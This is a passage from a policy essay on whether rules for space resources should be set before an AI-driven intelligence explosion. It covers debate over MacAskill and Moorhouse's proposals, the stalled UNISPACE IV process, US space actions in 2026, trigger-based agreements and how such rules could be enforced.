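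Moorhouse takes the case for delay seriously, because people may sign away things whose value they do not yet understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. To limit such mistakes, he considers cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when people made them, or barring anyone from staking more than, say, 10 per cent of their future resources. Agreements could also be temporary. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth.

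Of the paper's reasons for acting early, this is the one that better AI would do least to address. A superintelligence could draft a better treaty than any diplomat, but it could not restore uncertainty about who will win once the winner is clear.

### When AI works but does not settle the matter

Jordan Stone replied to Bouchard on the same day. He disclosed that he had applied to work at Forethought, and said that he would not comment directly on the post for that reason. (The post's author also hoped for a job there.)

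Stone argued that Bouchard considers only two futures: either alignment fails and everything goes badly, or it succeeds and AI solves everything. He described several in between. AI might be aligned to one company or government rather than to humanity as a whole, or several AIs might serve rivals with competing goals. Leaders might ignore good advice, or the law might keep AI out of government. AI might also be able to run robots that build more robots but lack the wisdom to solve governance problems.

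AI that loyally serves one company is the hardest of these cases for Bouchard. It is capable, and it is aligned in the sense that it does what its owner wants, but it will not produce fair rules for asteroids if its owner would rather take the asteroids. The case of ignored advice supports Stone's side less, because the remedy is to get governments used to good AI advice, which is not work on space. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about this case, since officials often choose advisers for their loyalty.

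Stone added three ways that decisions about space could outlast the arrival of AGI. Some countries and companies would already have physical access to the best asteroids, the Moon's poles and most launch capacity. Governments using AI would inherit whatever institutions for cooperation existed at the time. Early military systems, such as autonomous interceptors, could become entrenched. If AGI comes soon, the institutions are probably the most important, because there would be little mining or weaponry in space to inherit. Stone thinks that work on space now matters more if the intelligence explosion comes nearer 2060 than 2030, since a few firms might control a large space industry by then. He may be right, but a later date would also leave thirty more years to prepare.

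Bouchard answered that Stone had only confirmed the objection, because every case Stone described involved either a weakness in AI or a failure of safety, alignment or control. Bouchard counted lock-in as a failure of that kind. Bouchard also argued that if AGI locked in who controls space, it would lock in much else, including dictatorships, military power, class divisions and racism, and that nobody can fix all of that in ten years. If AGI would make existing injustices permanent, Bouchard concluded, then the problem to focus on is AGI itself, and singling out space is arbitrary.

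Bouchard defends the original dilemma here by using "alignment" more broadly. If alignment includes stopping a company from using obedient AI to take everything, then a rule against taking everything is alignment work, and Bouchard has no reason to put it off.

The charge that space is an arbitrary choice is harder to answer. Space differs from most of Bouchard's examples because dictators and dominant firms already have their power, while almost all of the wealth beyond Earth is unclaimed. Stopping people from claiming something is easier than taking it back, and a rule against such claims would not require a perfect world. But whoever controls the most powerful AI would probably also decide who gets the Solar System, and if Davidson is right, the contest could be over before anyone leaves Earth. A deal between the United States and China to share power would cover space along with everything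 else. Working on space therefore still has some value after Bouchard's reply, but less than working on who controls AI.

Bouchard may also be right that AGI itself is the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose several ways to slow an intelligence explosion. But people who cannot stop it still have reason to prepare for it.

### What would have to come first

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not want to divide up the stars now either. They suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without widespread approval. That would give people time to use superintelligence to work out how to govern settlement before it begins. They and Bouchard would all wait to decide who should eventually own what, but they disagree about whether the world needs a rule against early grabs before it can safely wait. This matters because a delay does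 little harm only if nobody uses it to take resources.

An agreement on interstellar probes might be fairly easy to reach. 80,000 Hours suggests that governments may put self-interest aside on very distant questions, because a single country is less likely than humanity to survive long enough to care about the answer. But governments that sign because the matter seems remote may change their minds when it stops seeming remote. And if the race for the Sun comes first, a ban on probes would not prevent it.

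A rule for the Solar System would do more good but would be harder to agree on, because companies already hope to mine there. It could leave open who gets what, since it would only have to hold from when someone could begin a grab until governments, with AI's help, had agreed on something better. If they began negotiating only when AGI arrived, they would need one year on Bouchard's figures and five on the illustrative ones above.

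## Are lasting rules for space being set now, and could better ones hold?

The argument that space governance can't wait rests partly on the claim that governments are about to make lasting rules for space. The events of 2026 are a first test of that claim. At the United Nations, governments could not even agree on an agenda for 2027, while the United States approved projects on a scale that no space treaty anticipated.

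### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves open

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article I leaves every country free to explore and use space, and Article VI requires each country to authorise and supervise what its companies do there. These articles do not settle who owns metal that a company mines from an asteroid.

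In 2015 the US Congress passed a law that lets US citizens own, use and sell whatever they recover in space, though it disclaims any American sovereignty over the places it comes from. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the ocean. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, take the same position on extraction. They also provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should coordinate with that country before acting. More than 50 countries had signed by 2025, but not China or Russia.

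The comparison with fishing works for small mines but not for the grab that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. If a company owns everything it extracts and no rule limits the amount, it could take Mercury apart without claiming to own the planet.

Ownership of land is more contested. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, argues that a private settlement fits the treaty better than a government one because it does not extend any country's sovereignty. But a land title is worth little unless a court will enforce it, and a country whose courts kept everyone but the owner off part of the Moon would be doing much of what Article II forbids.

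### The agreement expected by 2027

MacAskill and Moorhouse based their forecast of major new agreements by around 2027 mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants, which outsiders cannot check. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they also mention discussion of a new treaty. The public document they cite, *UNISPACE IV* (2024), is a discussion paper from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. It proposes a conference in Vienna in 2027, the 60th anniversary of the Outer Space Treaty. It suggests that governments might draft a declaration there and that more of them might join the existing treaties, but it does not propose a new treaty. The last full conference of this kind, in 1999, produced a declaration with 33 recommendations.

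UNOOSA wanted the decision on the conference made in June 2024, to leave time to prepare. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space makes that decision and acts only by consensus, so any of its 110 members can block a proposal. The General Assembly encouraged the committee to keep consulting, and Italy and Morocco led the talks, according to UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV* (2025). By June 2026 an Italian proposal for the conference had 30 co-sponsors, up from ten in an earlier draft. The United States, China and Russia are not among the co-sponsors listed in UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026).

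China nonetheless spoke in favour of the conference on the session's last day, and Russia supported further talks, but the members still could not agree to hold the conference. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026), the chair proposes a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. Italy would then take the outcome to the General Assembly in the autumn.

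The committee also failed to adopt a report on its session, which left it and its subcommittees without an agreed agenda for 2027. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes one of the disputes, in which the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", and China and several others would not give up the original. Lack of money had also shortened the session by a day. Italy was to seek agreement on the agenda by October.

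If governments approved the conference in the autumn, they would have about nine months to prepare. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* suggests a meeting of up to ten days in July 2027, with space resources as one topic alongside traffic, debris and activity on the Moon. A working group under the committee has separately been drafting principles on space resources, also due in 2027, but no country would have to follow them.

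So the forecast looks wrong about a treaty and doubtful about the date, though a declaration in 2027 is still possible. This weakens the argument that the world has a brief chance to influence a treaty. It weakens the argument about precedent less, because countries also make law by acting. When lawyers interpret a treaty, they look at what its members have done under it and whether the others objected. If mining goes ahead for twenty years without protest, it will be hard to argue that the treaty forbids it.

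### What the United States did in 2026

On 3 November the White House issued a proclamation, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space*. The passage Salter quotes declares the Solar System open to "the establishment of a permanent presence by American citizens". It claims no particular place, and the treaty already leaves space open to everyone. A later president could withdraw the proclamation, and its value as a precedent depends on how other governments respond.

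In March NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, promised about $20 billion over seven years for a base at the lunar south pole. In November the agency named eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, that will compete for up to $10 billion of deliveries, and it placed about $1.3 billion of launch and transport orders. Salter thinks a government settlement would count as the "use or occupation" mentioned in Article II. That reading seems too strict, because the treaty expects countries to build stations on the Moon and requires them to admit visitors from other countries, though it doesn't let them own the ground. But the pole has only a few ridges with nearly constant sunlight, and a country that builds on one will in practice keep it. That would be hard to undo, though controlling a few square kilometres of the Moon would not let anyone dominate the Earth.

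Also in November, the US Federal Communications Commission approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for a million satellites that would form an AI data centre in low orbit. Gough (2026), in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*, reports the reaction of the European Southern Observatory, which runs several of the world's most powerful telescopes in Chile. Its director general, Andreas Kaufer, said the project would "fundamentally alter the night sky for everyone on the planet" and called for international mechanisms to assess such plans. The observatory had sent the commission a technical analysis. In June it had also joined Chile and two astronomy organisations in sending the UN committee a paper on how governments should authorise very large constellations.

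Starmind would take up scarce room in orbit, and later operators would have to fit their satellites around it. But satellites in low orbit last only a few years, so a future regulator could shrink the fleet by refusing to license replacements. Starmind would also be small compared with the grabs that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. If each satellite collected 100 kilowatts, a figure assumed only to give a sense of scale, the full million would collect about half a per cent of the energy humanity uses.

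In the filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX describes factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar material, and calls this "the first space-based industrial economy at scale". This is still a plan, and Guerra points out in *The Space Gold Rush* that no company has yet shown it can extract anything in space, let alone at a profit. As long as such factories needed parts, staff and customers on Earth, the US government could regulate them like any other business, but it would have much less control over them if they came to make nearly all their own parts.

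Later law could therefore still apply to almost everything that happened in 2026. The part most likely to last is the assumption behind the Starmind approval, that a company whose plans affect the whole world needs permission only from its own government.

### The rules that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a range of possible rules. The strictest would ban anyone from owning or using space resources. A milder one would require UN approval before anyone claimed or used them, and the mildest would be a widely endorsed norm. Any of these could be temporary, and could cover objects in orbit, resources elsewhere in the Solar System, or resources beyond it. The authors think a clause requiring broad consent for missions to other stars might get into a new treaty without much resistance, because space lawyers currently pay the subject little attention.

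MacAskill returned to these ideas in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, warning that many of the essay's proposals could be misguided or even harmful. He puts more weight there on decisions by the United States, and suggests norms for small mines that would still make sense for enormous ones. A clause on travel beyond the Solar System could exempt missions that inspectors had verified as scientific.

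He also wants major new laws to expire unless legislators renew them. His example is Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network. Its members founded it under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent terms five years later. Those terms took effect four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because the first terms were temporary.

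MacAskill suggests that laws could expire after 20 years. If technology moved ten times as fast as today, a 20-year law would span 200 years' worth of change, so he also suggests letting laws expire after the world has done a set amount of computation. Neither method addresses who gains when a law lapses. Intelsat's members all wanted the network to continue, which gave them a reason to renegotiate, but a country halfway through building a Dyson swarm would want a ban on Dyson swarms to expire. Expiry dates therefore suit permissions better than prohibitions, because a miner whose licence lapses has to apply for a new one.

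### A trigger at 1 per cent

The paper's most distinctive idea is the conditional or "if-then" agreement, whose usefulness depends on its trigger. For general planning, the paper suggests defining the start of an intelligence explosion as the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. AI companies hold most of the evidence on whether that point has been reached, and it is hard to interpret. For instance, OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46 per cent of certain research tasks, but this does not mean that they do 46 per cent of the work.

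The other trigger, a space economy 1 per cent of the size of Earth's, would now mean about $1.2 trillion a year, since world output is roughly $120 trillion. Commonly quoted estimates already put the space economy at some $600 billion, but they include satellite television and navigation devices. Under that definition, ordinary commercial growth could trigger the agreement without an industrial explosion. A definition limited to industry that uses off-world materials would start from zero. Guerra cites a projection that the whole lunar economy could be worth $127 billion by 2050, about a tenth of the threshold.

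The amount of warning depends on how fast the space economy grows compared with Earth's. If the space economy doubles every *s* years and Earth's doubles every *e* years, the ratio of the first to the second doubles 1/*s* − 1/*e* times a year. That ratio must double 6.6 times for the space economy to grow from 1 per cent of Earth's to the same size.

| Space economy doubles every | Earth's economy doubles every | Time from 1% to 10% | Time from 1% to 100% |
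|---|---|---|---|
| Year | (no growth) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Year | 2 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| Year | Year | never | never |
| Month | Year | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

With yearly doubling and a stagnant Earth economy, 6.6 years would be ample time if countries had already agreed what happens when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of Earth's. If they started negotiating only then and took five years, as in the earlier illustration, the space economy would be 32 per cent of Earth's by the time they signed. With monthly doubling, they would have no time to negotiate.

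The third row of the table shows a flaw in using a ratio. During an industrial explosion, Earth's economy might grow as fast as the one in space, in which case the agreement would never take effect, however large space industry became. Using a fixed amount would avoid this.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not say who would do the measuring. National statistics offices could, but they depend on company accounts and often publish more than a year late. With yearly doubling, a figure of 1 per cent published a year late would come out when the true figure was already 2 per cent. A lunar factory that built satellites for its owner would sell nothing, so someone would have to estimate the value of its output. Measuring the energy that collectors in space gather might be easier, since other countries could check much of it with telescopes.

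Governments have tried a conditional agreement on space resources before. In the Moon Agreement of 1979, they agreed to set up an international system for managing the Moon's resources once exploiting them was about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined. The countries most likely to mine the Moon did not want to commit to sharing it, even though the condition made signing easier, as MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect.

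### Could such rules hold?

Any rule has to restrain the country most able to break it. A member can leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving one year's notice, and no court or police force could stop a superpower that ignored it. MacAskill's best answer is that countries can watch one another and respond. He suggests that the United States might pledge to cap the new power generation it builds each year, and China might then do the same. Both would keep their word because cheating would end the arrangement. This works as long as no single round of cheating is decisive. With yearly doubling, a rival would probably notice a breach in time to copy it, but with monthly doubling, one breach might be decisive.

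Rules for companies are easier to enforce, and American law may matter as much for them as anything the UN produces. An aerospace engineer replying to Moorhouse's 2022 article on space governance argued that US regulations are more detailed and forceful than broad international agreements, and that Americans have a better chance of influencing them. The 19 countries that had signed the Artemis Accords by then accounted for 1,601 of the 1,807 objects launched in 2021. In 2026, one US agency approved a million satellites while the UN committee could not approve its own report, which supports the engineer's argument. But American law can stop an American company from taking too much only if the US government wants it stopped, and it doesn't protect other countries from the United States.

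Early rules could also make matters worse. If "UN approval" meant approval by the space committee, each of its 110 members could block any mining project and would have a reason to keep that power. If it meant approval by the Security Council, the five permanent members would have a veto and could divide the Solar System among themselves. Negotiators might also write the United States' permissive policy into the rules, which would make it much harder to reverse. A cap on how much anyone may take before a wider agreement exists would be less likely to do such harm.

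The case against restrictions is that they would discourage people from going to space at all. Zitelmann (2026), in *What history can teach us about the future of property rights*, blames the lack of property rights for much of the slow progress since the Moon landings. He imagines a rule that would let anyone who reached an asteroid and began mining claim all of it and sell shares in it, and he expects this to start a race. He is probably right, but a race in which the first to arrive takes everything is what MacAskill and Moorhouse want to avoid. Zitelmann's own history also suggests that full ownership isn't essential to settlement. He notes that settlers in the American West farmed and traded land long before any government recognised their titles, and he expects settlement in space to begin the same way.

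A time-limited mining right could keep most of the incentive to invest. An investor who discounts future income at 10 per cent a year would pay 94 per cent as much for 30 years of steady income as for the same income for ever, or 77 per cent as much at a discount rate of 5 per cent. A lease would be worth relatively less if income arrived late or grew quickly, as it might in space, but 30-year leases on individual sites would still give companies a strong reason to mine without giving them permanent ownership of whole asteroids.

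Salter would rely on competition, since residents could leave a badly run private settlement for a better one. He accepts that competition matters less early on, when there are few settlements to choose from. A first mover would also have the most power during that period.

### Taking the argument to space lawyers

Few people can press for any of these rules. Jordan Stone has estimated that the equivalent of about three people work full time on space governance with the long-term future in mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the small size of the wider field helps, because there are few experts to convince. But Forethought acknowledges that the relevant people do not seriously discuss rules for rapid expansion, presumably because they consider such expansion extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

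Stone and Chase Hamilton are forming a new organisation out of Forethought to change that, after a six-month research programme on the subject. They plan to study orbital data centres, military activity beyond Earth orbit and the use of AI to combine space surveillance data. They also want to write proposals that people in space policy could put into practice, and may start a fellowship. Stone is separating from Forethought because he thinks the two audiences need different explanations. Forethought's readers know about AI and have to learn about space, while space lawyers and officials would first need persuading that advanced AI matters to their work. He expects Forethought itself to do less research on space after the split.
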